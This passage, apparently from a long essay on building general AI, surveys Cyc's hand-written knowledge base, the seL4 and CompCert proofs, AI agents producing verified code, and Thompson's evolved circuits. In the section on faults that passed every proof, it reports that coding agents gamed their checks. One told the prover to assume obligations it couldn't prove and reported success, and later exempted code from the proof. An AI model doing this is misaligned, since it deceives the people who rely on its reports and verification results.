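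- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- Anyone who sees something happen knows who did it and what they did.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The rule about loving one's children looks like this in logic:

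$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{is-a}(x,\text{Person}) \wedge \text{parent}(x,y)\big) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)$$

The proof starts by assuming that $p$ is not smiling and derives a contradiction. Since $d$ is $p$'s daughter, she is $p$'s child, so $p$ loves her. Since $p$ sees her take her first step, $p$ knows that someone $p$ loves has accomplished something significant. This makes $p$ happy, so $p$ smiles. That contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes, and the steps of the proof also serve as the explanation.

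The logic is sound, but the rules are only usually true. A parent who has just had terrible news may not smile. So Cyc treats the result as an argument rather than a proof. It collects arguments on both sides and applies further rules to choose between them, such as preferring the more specific argument. Teachers mostly sit at work, but gym teachers mostly don't, so Cyc uses the second rule for a gym teacher.

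Long arguments need more caution. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps within seconds. If each step holds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them hold with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The conclusion may still be true for another reason, but a reader who finds every step plausible could easily trust the argument too much.

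### Finding the right rules in time

Inferring the parent's smile takes six rules, but a program has to find those six among tens of millions. A general theorem prover, which tries to combine statements of any kind until it reaches the answer, is far too slow. Lenat's team spent years looking for a fast general prover before deciding that there probably isn't one.

They then separated what Cyc knows from how it reasons. Each assertion has a clear version in CycL, but Cyc can also store it in other forms that suit special-purpose reasoners. One reasoner handles relations that form chains, such as Austin being in Texas, Texas being in the United States, and so on up to the Milky Way. It works out all such chains in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in one step. Another solves equations with the quadratic formula. At each stage, Cyc uses the most efficient reasoner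 that can make progress, then repeats the process on what is left of the problem until it has an answer or runs out of time.

When Cyc was too slow for a customer's problem, the team showed Cyc's chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The team often turned the answer into a new reasoner. Cyc had 20 of them in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

Cyc kept the general prover as a last resort. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat wrote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. The team had "quietly" turned it off about ten years earlier. The only effect he reported was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

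So Cyc can hold every fact an answer requires and still fail to find the answer, and the team accepted this. Cyc's programmers got by with many narrow methods and wrote more when those failed. This partly answers the worry that rules for picking out relevant knowledge would themselves need knowledge of almost everything. Liu cites a count of 1,097 reasoners in 2007, so the number barely grew over the next 16 years. Perhaps the programmers had covered most kinds of everyday reasoning, or perhaps their customers kept bringing them similar problems.

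### What it cost

Liu puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That comes to

$$\frac{30{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000} = 15{,}000 \text{ assertions per person-year}$$

$$\frac{\$200{,}000{,}000}{30{,}000{,}000} \approx \$6.67 \text{ per assertion}$$

With 250 eight-hour days in a year, this is one assertion every eight minutes for each employee, including the programmers who wrote the reasoners.

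Lenat had expected each new piece of knowledge to make the next one easier to add. In 1995 he reported about a million assertions after 100 person-years of work, or 10,000 per person-year. The average over the whole project is only 50% higher. Liu's data show a bigger change late in the project, with assertions costing about a seventh as much after 2015 as before 2010. That might be the effect Lenat predicted, or it might be because much of the work by then was for businesses, and it's easier to formalize rules a company has already written down than to work out what everyone knows.

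Cyc did not take an extraordinary amount of labour. It took two-fifths of what IBM put into OS/360, and less than Turing estimated for a program that could pass for a person. The greater problem was time. About 50 people worked on Cyc for 40 years, and Lenat and Marcus say that experiments with larger teams generally lowered total output, because the work became less coherent and the chains of command grew longer. This resembles Brooks's Law, which concerns late projects, though Cyc had no deadline.

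Nobody knew how much there was to write. The original plan called for a million rules. By 2001, according to Liu, Lenat thought Cyc would need 100 million assertions to know as much as a typical person. At the project's average speed of 750,000 a year, the team would need another 93 years to write the remaining 70 million.

### What Cyc can do, and who has checked

Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, survived on contracts. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that finds patients for clinical studies. Doctors type a request in English, and the system is supposed to explain why it chose each patient. Liu looked for other uses and found mostly ordinary expert systems and database searches, which IBM or Oracle also sell. He found no sign that common sense gave Cycorp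 an advantage over these competitors, no results on public benchmarks, and no evidence of general intelligence.

Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, reported that AI researchers generally considered Cyc "a very elaborate failure", but he thought outsiders couldn't judge it properly. People had checked its assertions by hand, so nearly all were presumably true, and a search for errors would reveal little. The important question was what Cyc lacked, and nobody has a complete list of common sense to compare it with. Davis asked Cycorp to publish more examples and to choose its own task on which Cyc did well. He granted that Cycorp's customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid the bills for 30 years.

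Even Wolfram, a well-placed admirer, couldn't get access to Cyc. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) writes that Lenat promised him access several times but never gave it. Lenat eventually admitted he was afraid Wolfram would think Cyc was "bogus". Marcus, Lenat's co-author, called the project neither a success nor a failure, and thought its secrecy was its biggest problem from an academic point of view.

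Lenat and Marcus defended Cyc mainly on grounds of trust. They listed 16 requirements for a general AI that people could rely on where mistakes have serious consequences. It should explain its answers, reason by deduction, induction and analogy, infer the best explanation of what it sees, and understand what other people know. It should handle words like "every" and "believes", revise its conclusions, weigh arguments, keep contexts apart and know its own limits. It also needs explicit ethics, enough speed, enough command of language and the physical world, and broad knowledge. They conceded that Cyc was often too slow, knew too little and handled English less well than chatbots. Its great strength was that it could show every step behind an answer and where each rule came from.

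A real advantage of a written system is that someone can check a single answer by reading only the rules behind it. Nobody could check all of Cyc, because at one assertion a minute a full-time reader would need 250 years. Liu retells a case in which Cyc inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it. Anyone who reads that argument can see the mistake. Cyc had a rule that bronze stays bronze when it melts, but no rule that a statue has to keep its shape.

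Mistakes of omission are harder to catch. Cyc's answers depend on which arguments its reasoners find before time runs out, and the list of steps it took doesn't include counter-arguments it never reached. So a reader who doesn't already know the answer is wrong may find nothing to object to. Cyc's explanations are much easier to check than a trained network's weights, but checking them isn't formal verification, because nobody has a specification of common sense to prove the answers against.

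### A hybrid with language models

Lenat and Marcus proposed to combine Cyc with language models, which they considered fluent but unreliable. Cyc could check a model's answers for contradictions, or generate millions of obvious truths to train it on. The model could translate English into CycL, which Cyc had never been able to do well enough. When Cyc's team tried this with GPT-3, on a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the translation treated the date as the thing that touched the object. They hoped that even a garbled draft might save work. Language models have improved enormously since then, so this one failure is weak evidence about whether the plan would work today.

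Cycorp had already tried a similar division of labour with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical analysis linked mutations to diseases, but many of the links were accidental. For each link, Cyc searched for a chain of causes, such as a mutation that affects a protein, which affects a reaction, which eventually weakens the patient's bones. The chain also predicted other things, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that researchers could look for in the patient records.

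This kind of explanation can support a claim from any source. If Cyc justified a language model's answer, people could use its argument to verify the answer, but not to learn how the network reached it or what the network would do with the next question.

### Was the mistake the handwriting or the logic?

Cycorp's secrecy explains why nobody knows how much common sense Cyc has, but not why Cyc never came to learn mostly on its own. A machine that could educate itself by reading would have been worth far more than the contracts that supported Cycorp, so the company would have had a strong reason to sell it. Yet in 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described people checking each new rule by hand.

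Wolfram made a stronger case against formal logic, arguing that it is too narrow a way to represent the world. His own system can state that Mars is a planet in the solar system, but it also has an algorithm that computes where Mars is. Cyc's programmers moved in the same direction whenever they replaced slow general deduction with a special method. Some knowledge is also hard to put into statements of any kind. Lenat and Marcus admitted that even English may not be able to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

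But Wolfram's system is also the product of about forty years of deliberate design, and he says it is larger than Cyc. So people can write a great deal of knowledge by hand if it is systematic enough. But his system couldn't solve problems like this one: Mary has 7 marbles and 3 fall down a drain, so how many does she have? A program needs common sense to know that the marbles in the drain are gone. Wolfram wanted to try such problems on Cyc, but Lenat never took him up on it.

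Language models learned from text to work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. This is the clearest evidence against Lenat's original argument that a machine can't learn much from text until people have given it common sense. In 1995 he used the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." He argued that a program needs knowledge that statistics can't supply to know that "they" means the police. Language models now handle such sentences routinely without a hand-written rule about police. Wolfram suspects that language models could also generate many of the statements Lenat's team entered by hand.

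So Lenat was wrong that people have to write common sense before a machine can learn. Cyc is weaker evidence on whether people could write all of it. His team could always add another rule, but they had counted on the machine to take over after the first million. When it didn't, they faced a job of unknown size that they couldn't speed up by hiring more people.

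## Proved software: seL4, CompCert and programs verified by AI agents

Engineers have specifications for some software, though nobody has one for common sense. Once engineers have proved that a program meets its specification, other programmers can rely on the program without reading it. Such programs would make very good layers for an AGI, if people are to write one in layers.

The best-known examples of proved software are seL4, an operating-system core, and CompCert, a C compiler. People wrote both programs and their proofs by hand, and for a long time the labour this took was the main reason not to try it on anything much larger. AI agents can now do much of this work, but they have also produced programs that passed every proof and still contained serious faults.

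### How seL4's proof reaches the code

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. It decides which program runs next and which memory each program may use, so a fault in the kernel can break everything that runs on it. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers kept as much code as possible out of it, including nearly all the code that operates devices.

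The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what the kernel does, an executable specification adds how, and the C program is what runs. The paper *seL4* illustrates this with the scheduler, which chooses the next thread (a strand of a running program) to get the processor. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may choose any thread that is ready, or an idle thread that does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches a queue for each priority level, starting from the highest, and takes the first ready thread it finds. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers.

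One description refines another if everything it can do is something the other allows. Taking the first ready thread of the highest priority is one way to choose "any thread that is ready", so the executable scheduler refines the abstract one. To prove this for the whole kernel, the team defined a relation $R$ that holds when an abstract state $\sigma$ and a more detailed state $s$ represent the same situation. They then proved, for every kind of step the kernel can take, that

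$$R(\sigma,s)\,\wedge\,(s\to s')\;\Rightarrow\;\exists\,\sigma'.\;(\sigma\to\sigma')\,\wedge\,R(\sigma',s')$$

In words, if the two states match and the detailed kernel takes a step, the abstract kernel can take a step that makes them match again. So if they match at the start, they match however long the kernel runs. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

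Proving invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation, took 80 percent of the effort in the first of the two refinement proofs. The team proved more than 150 of them. For example, each entry in a scheduler queue points to its neighbours, and the neighbours have to point back. The team had to show that no operation in the kernel breaks these links, including operations that have nothing to do with scheduling.

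An invariant often records why code works. seL4 checks a single pointer to decide whether it can safely reuse a block of memory. This is enough only because every object in use has a permission record, and the kernel keeps these records in a tree where the record for any object inside the block is a descendant of the block's own record. If the block's record has no descendants, nothing can still refer to the block's contents. The designers had this reason in mind when they wrote the code. Someone who got the same code from a blind search would have to discover the reason before they could prove the code correct.

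The designers also made the kernel easier to verify. They avoided some features of C, let devices interrupt the kernel only at a few chosen points, and changed the code when a small change would save a lot of proof work. Before verification began in earnest, other people's use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the C code. Verification revealed another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos or misreadings of the specification. In one, the hardware used the value 255 to mean "no interrupt", but a line of the kernel checked for zero instead.

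The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, small defects turned up in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about compilers and hardware. This is the developers' own count, but independent tests of other proved programs show the same pattern.

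The trusted base has also shrunk since 2009. The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C code, so seL4's users no longer have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust any device that can write directly to memory. The proof that programs can't read each other's secrets also leaves out timing, so a program might learn something from how long an operation takes.

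### CompCert and the random tests

CompCert's developers proved, roughly, that if a C program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, the machine code does only what the C program allows. CompCert translates a program in many small passes, each from one language to the next. The developers proved each pass separately, and the proofs chain together like seL4's refinements. The result depends on the correctness of the formal definitions of C and the machine's language, the proof checker, and any part of the compiler outside the proved passes.

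*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes an unusually good test of CompCert and other C compilers. The test used Csmith, a tool that generates random valid C programs. Testers compile each program with several compilers and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years, Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

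CompCert's faults were in its unverified front end, the part that reads the source code, according to kirancodes' *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The seL4 project quotes the Csmith team's finding that CompCert had none of the middle-stage errors they found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent on testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith couldn't find errors that produced wrong code.

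Random tests can't prove that a compiler is free of errors. But the same tests found errors in the corresponding stages of every other compiler tested, so the proof is very probably why they found none in CompCert's. CompCert also performs fewer optimizations than the largest compilers, which leaves fewer places for errors.

### What a hundred million lines would cost

Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). With all its libraries and generated parts, the proof came to 200,000 lines, which would fill about 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so the proof took about nine times as much work.

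A program of 100 million lines, the size that supporters of hand-written AI gave for macOS, would cost at the same rate

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} \times 20 = 200{,}000 \text{ person-years}$$

and would need a billion lines of proof. That is 40 times the labour that IBM put into OS/360. No company would pay for it, but the calculation assumes that the cost grows in a straight line, and it could be far too low or far too high.

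That estimate might be too low because long statements are disproportionately hard to prove. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that proof size grows with the square of statement size. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, this held across 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from seL4 and a public archive of proofs. For this reason, microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) objects to comparing projects by their ratio of proof to code. If the square law applied to whole systems, a system 10,000 times the size of seL4 would need 100 million times the work, or two billion person-years.

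However, the square law is also an argument for dividing the system. Suppose a statement of size $s$ costs $s^2$ to prove, and engineers can split it into $k$ equal statements that they prove separately. The total is then

$$k \times \left(\frac{s}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{s^2}{k}$$

With 10,000 parts, each the size of seL4, the estimate returns to 200,000 person-years, plus the work of proving that the parts fit together. The amount of that work depends on how independent the parts are. When the seL4 team added an operation that ran several existing ones in sequence, they needed a day to write it and less than a week to prove it. When they added a new kind of single-use permission, they changed less than 5 percent of the code, but the change broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort.

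The straight-line estimate might also be far too high. Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and the team expected a similar kernel to need only six person-years of proof. At that rate, 100 million lines would take 60,000 person-years. Klein (2017), the lead author of the seL4 paper, thought that people could make verification five times cheaper.

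Most of the code might not need a proof. A proved kernel can stop a faulty text editor from changing another program's memory, so engineers can concentrate on the parts whose failure would be dangerous. This works only if they configure the system properly, and Andronick warns that building on a verified kernel doesn't make the whole system verified. This isolation is also less useful for an AGI than for an operating system, because a kernel can limit which files an AGI opens but can't make the AGI's advice correct.

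### Agents on small tasks

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested whether language models could write proved programs. They collected 12,504 formal specifications and removed any existing solutions. A model had to supply the code and the proof. One task was to write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the two inputs. An automatic checker either accepted the answer or returned error messages, and on most tasks the model had five attempts.

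The success rate depended heavily on the language. The share of tasks that at least one of nine models solved was 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18 percent. Dafny and Verus have automatic solvers that fill in many of the small steps, whereas a model that uses Lean has to write more of the proof itself. Most solvable tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, so the results don't show whether models could verify a large program.

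Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of the successful answers. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language. So in nearly a quarter of the sample, the checker had confirmed something other than what people wanted.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, from February 2026, took on a much more interconnected task. Models had to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq, the language of CompCert's proof, into Lean, and prove each translation equivalent to the original. More than 90 percent of the statements depend on earlier ones, and one chain includes 61 others. When a model tried to translate more than nine of these dependencies at once, it always failed. So the team gave it the earlier translations as finished parts, and it had to prove only the new statement. With this layered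 method, which people also use for operating systems, models did 97 percent of the statements without help. A person spent about 15 hours on six very hard ones, and the models then finished the remaining 33.

Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years, and calculates a speed-up of more than 350 times. This estimate is rough. It allows 2.5 years for the proofs, based on a typical rate of 2,558 verified lines per person-year. That rate gives about 2.5 years for the textbook's 6,000 lines, but nearly ten for the 25,000 lines of Lean that the models produced. The speed-up would be lower if the 15 hours included the time spent building the system that set and checked the tasks.

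Translation also has an advantage over most programming because the original serves as the specification. Even so, "equivalent" was difficult to define. Under the simplest definition, any true statement counts as a translation of any other, so a model could have translated "my C++ compiler is correct" as "1 = 1". Theorem Labs also had to require that the parts of each statement match.

He et al. worked on seL4 itself, training small language models to suggest the next step of a proof. Their program tries the suggestions in the proof checker, discards any that lead to a false statement, and continues from the most promising one. It proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a set taken from seL4, where an earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8 percent. Experts who worked with the program wrote about 80 percent less proof themselves. This is the factor of five that Klein had hoped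 for, but it applies only to writing proofs after someone has stated the theorems.

### Agents on whole programs

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and just under five hours late that year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also finds that horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with its March 2025 estimate of about seven months.

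This is long enough for most single steps of a proof like seL4's. The project has about 20,000 theorems and lemmas. If proving them all took 20 person-years, at 2,000 hours a year, each took two hours on average, or four if later additions doubled the total effort. But somebody has to decide which lemmas to prove, and this has been harder for agents than proving them.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 whole software projects with 2,705 specifications in all. In the paper's illustrative example, one specification requires a new bank account to have a balance of zero. The agent has 90 minutes to write every function and prove every specification. The strongest agent tested, which ran on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The runner-up completed eight, although it was often still writing proofs when its time ran out.

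If failures were spread at random, even the strongest agent would have completed almost nothing. A project has about 63 specifications on average, and

$$0.873^{63} \approx 0.0002$$

The failures were concentrated in a few projects, where groups of specifications depended on the same missing invariant. In completed projects, more than 70 percent of the typical proof consisted of lemmas the agent had invented, and nearly all of these projects reused some lemma for several specifications. Agents settled on their code early and then kept working on the proof, even when different code would have been easier to prove.

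In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) addressed this last problem by developing the code and the proof together. They worked on key-value stores, databases that keep copies of data on several computers. One specification requires that someone who changes an entry and then reads it back sees the change, even if a different computer answers. Testing is a poor way to check this because messages can arrive in an enormous number of orders.

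In their system, an agent writes part of the design and leaves gaps, and the proof checker can check the finished parts for consistency before the gaps are filled. If the agent gets stuck on a step, a second agent suggests lemmas or tells it to start again with a different design. For one specification, the first design kept all the data on each computer in one large object, and the proof stalled. The next design gave every entry its own small table, which split the proof into easy cases. The system satisfied all seven specifications, taking an average of 6.8 hours and $106 for each. Ordinary coding agents with the same budget satisfied only two. Human experts had needed 9 to 12 months for one of the seven.

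This process resembles growing a program. The system tries many designs, keeps what passes and chooses the fastest of the finished candidates. Yet the result is easier to verify than most programs people write, because the search has to find a reason for each part as well as the part itself, and the checker rejects any reason that doesn't hold. So a search doesn't have to produce something inscrutable. Conrad's evolved spam patterns and the weights of a neural network come without reasons because the scoring measures only the output. Researchers can still prove some facts about a trained network, but they have to find the reasons themselves. Agarwal and colleagues could require proofs only because experts had first written exact specifications.

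### Faults that passed every proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments by lines of code. Under Philipp's supervision, coding agents wrote security software, including encryption routines and the protocols that computers use to set up private connections. A person wrote 1,800 of the collection's 77,700 lines. The checker generated 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements it needs to establish, and the agents' code and proofs satisfied all of them.

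For some of the simpler encryption routines, these obligations show that the code computes the right function. For every network protocol and for the newer encryption schemes, which are meant to resist quantum computers, they show only that the code avoids certain errors, such as reading outside a block of memory or using a value before setting it. Code that avoids these errors can still do the wrong thing.

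One of the agents made such a mistake in SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer. Both sides have to compute the same secret keys by putting four values through a scrambling function. The standard requires the order on the left, and the agent used the order on the right:

$$\text{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \text{id}) \qquad\qquad \text{HASH}(K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, \text{id})$$

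The program passed every proof, and the opening exchange with another computer succeeded because it doesn't use these keys. The first encrypted message then failed against OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed the mistake, because both copies would have made it.

Another fault was in the agent's code for an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. The code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The code passed the proofs, and for the smallest version it also passed the official tests. Only the official tests for the larger versions revealed the fault.

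The agents also cheated. When one of them couldn't prove some of the obligations, it told the checker to assume them and reported success. Philipp found this when he reviewed the code, and forbade it. The agent later marked many parts of the code as outside the proof instead. He couldn't ban that automatically, because some code, such as the networking code, has to stay outside. In Vero, 14 percent of the strongest agent's remaining failures were attempts that the grader rejected as cheating.

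Philipp estimates that agents cut the human time needed for this kind of work by a factor of 20 to 40. The figure comes from one comparison. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a similar version of FrodoKEM, and Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agent. Both proofs showed only that the code avoids errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much human time agents save on a full proof of correctness.

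Kirancodes looked for faults in a program that did have strong proofs, a version of the compression software zlib that ten agents had written and verified in Lean. Its main theorem states that for any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d$$

On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that returned the data unchanged, without compressing it. The proofs also cover the compression method, but the example shows that an impressive theorem can leave out what a program is for.

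Kirancodes had an AI agent attack the software for a weekend. The agent ran the program 105 million times on deliberately damaged files and other odd inputs, and found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found that a 156-byte file could crash the unverified part that opens ZIP archives. The file is marked as containing an enormous amount of data, and the program tries to reserve memory for all of it.

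The same trick uncovered a more serious fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs when it runs. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes of memory. But the computer does this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at $2^{64}$. If a file claims the largest possible size, $n = 2^{64} - 1$, the result is

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) - 2^{64} = 23$$

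The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more than that into them. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers often use to take over a computer. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The proofs about zlib were still valid, because they assumed the runtime was correct.

### Making proved parts fit together

The runtime fault arose because the archive reader passed on whatever size the file gave, while the runtime was written on the assumption that no request would be impossibly large. If the runtime's specification had required $24 + n < 2^{64}$, anyone verifying the archive reader would have had to prove that its requests stay within that limit, and the attempt would have failed. Proved parts are safe to combine only when someone has written down what each needs from the others and proved that the others supply it.

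Two complete proofs may still not fit together. Compiling seL4 with CompCert would not be enough to prove the machine code correct, because the two proofs use separate definitions of C, and seL4's includes assumptions about its usual compiler that go beyond the official standard. Someone would also have to prove that the definitions agree on every line of the kernel. The seL4 team instead checked the machine code that their usual compiler produced. Theorem Labs avoided this problem because its finished parts all belonged to one system, and the checker compared every connection between them.

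Even when all the specifications fit together, they may not require what users want. Agarwal and colleagues found that one of their agents had satisfied a specification with a data store whose condition for accepting new data was always false. The proof succeeded because a store that never accepts data can't return inconsistent data. This run didn't include the system's usual check that rejects trivial solutions. In Vero, agents sometimes replaced a fast method with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct, which the specifications allowed because they had no speed requirements.

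Machines can find some bad specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method catches specifications that contradict themselves, but it will pass one that is consistent and describes the wrong behavior. FrodoKEM's designers had published official tests, and SSH could be tested against an independent program, but a new kind of program may have neither.

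As proofs become easier to produce, people will spend more of their effort on specifications. seL4's abstract specification is about a third as long as its C code. At that ratio, a program of 100 million lines would need about 33 million lines of specification, more than one person could learn in a 20-year career. Much shorter statements are possible for some purposes. The seL4 team proved, for example, that no program can change another's data without permission. Users can understand this guarantee without reading the full specification, and decide whether it's what they want. Nobody has written a comparably short statement of what a general intelligence should do.

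## Evolved circuits that work for reasons nobody designed

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that does one very simple job on a small corner of a chip. After months of work, people still couldn't fully explain it. Unlike the people who proved seL4 correct, they had no designers to ask why each part was there.

### Two tones and no clock

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a square of 10 × 10 cells on a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into the chip's memory. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND, and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Eighteen bits control each cell, so 1,800 bits describe the whole circuit.

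The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson didn't allow a clock, which sends out regular pulses, or a resistor and capacitor, though an engineer would normally use one of these methods to time the waves. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while the tones repeat every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

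He started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. If $i_t$ is the total for burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, the score was proportional to

$$\left|\;k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t\;-\;k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\;\right|$$

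A circuit scored well if its average output differed greatly between the two tones, regardless of which tone produced the higher output. Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, the search got stuck on such circuits. He had also tried a cruder score that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, but it failed. He stressed that a score has to reward very small improvements.

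The best circuit in each generation passed unchanged into the next. The other 49 were offspring with 2.7 random changes each on average, and higher-scoring circuits were more likely to be chosen as parents. The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one was mostly copying its input, and by generation 1,400 it produced waveforms that made no sense as digital logic. The output looked right at generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

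Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after about 250,000 five-second tests, which took two weeks in total. A string of 1,800 bits has about $10^{542}$ possible values, so blind guessing would have been hopeless.

### What people could explain

Thompson first looked for cells with no path to the output, and ruled out about half the circuit. A program then fixed cells at constant values, one at a time, and released any cell that lowered the score when fixed. With some help from Thompson, this left 32 cells that mattered. A few of them had no connection to the output. One cell computed a value that went nowhere, yet the circuit failed badly when he held it constant. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

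According to Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware*, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell spent months analysing the circuit and called the way it works "bizarre". They divided it into three groups of cells. When the input goes high, the first two groups settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds, and the third holds the output constant. The input then stays high for 50,000 nanoseconds if the tone is 10 kHz and 500,000 if it is 1 kHz. Thompson and Layzell could find no activity in the circuit during this time. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, the output is correct for the length of the pulse that just ended.

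They measured the power consumption, routed internal signals out of the chip, and built a detector for very short pulses, but found nothing. A digital simulation of the circuit didn't do the task, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

They did work out most of the rest. When the input goes low, the first group starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted, and the other two groups turn this brief difference into a steady output. The timing of the signals between the groups is critical. The unconnected cells sit on or beside the paths of these signals and probably fine-tune the delays. They did not explain how the length of the pulse affects the first group. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, suggest stray capacitance, meaning that some part of the chip slowly gains or loses charge although nobody put a capacitor there.

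Some circuits with loops work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, which five-second tests would never reveal. Thompson and Layzell judged this very unlikely in this circuit, because every pulse returns the logic to the same fixed state. They based this judgement on the wiring, without knowing how the circuit measures time. Their argument isn't a proof, because the unexplained effect operates while the logic is static, so the reset may not clear it.

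### Temperature and the particular chip

The circuit's only time reference is the physical behaviour of its parts, which changes with temperature. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that occurred during its evolution. When Thompson heated it to 43 °C and cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output became unsteady for one of the tones each time.

When he loaded the best circuit into another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another circuit from the final population was nearly perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same model. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that other evolved circuits were similarly sensitive to temperature and to the individual piece of silicon.

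Hand-made circuits can have this problem too. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, designed a simple oscillator without a clock and loaded it into four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of about 6 percent. Any circuit that relies on the exact delays of its cells will vary like this. Digital engineers avoid this with a clock that gives every cell time to settle, a precaution Thompson had deliberately left out.

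### The oscillator that was a radio

Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. For circuits that ran faster than 60 Hz, the score was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\Big(f_{\text{target}} - \big|f_{\text{target}} - f\big|\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency over 20 samples, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest sampled frequencies, and $k$ is a constant. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell had to reward a strong output, even if it was only noise, to give the search something to improve. Ten of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency.

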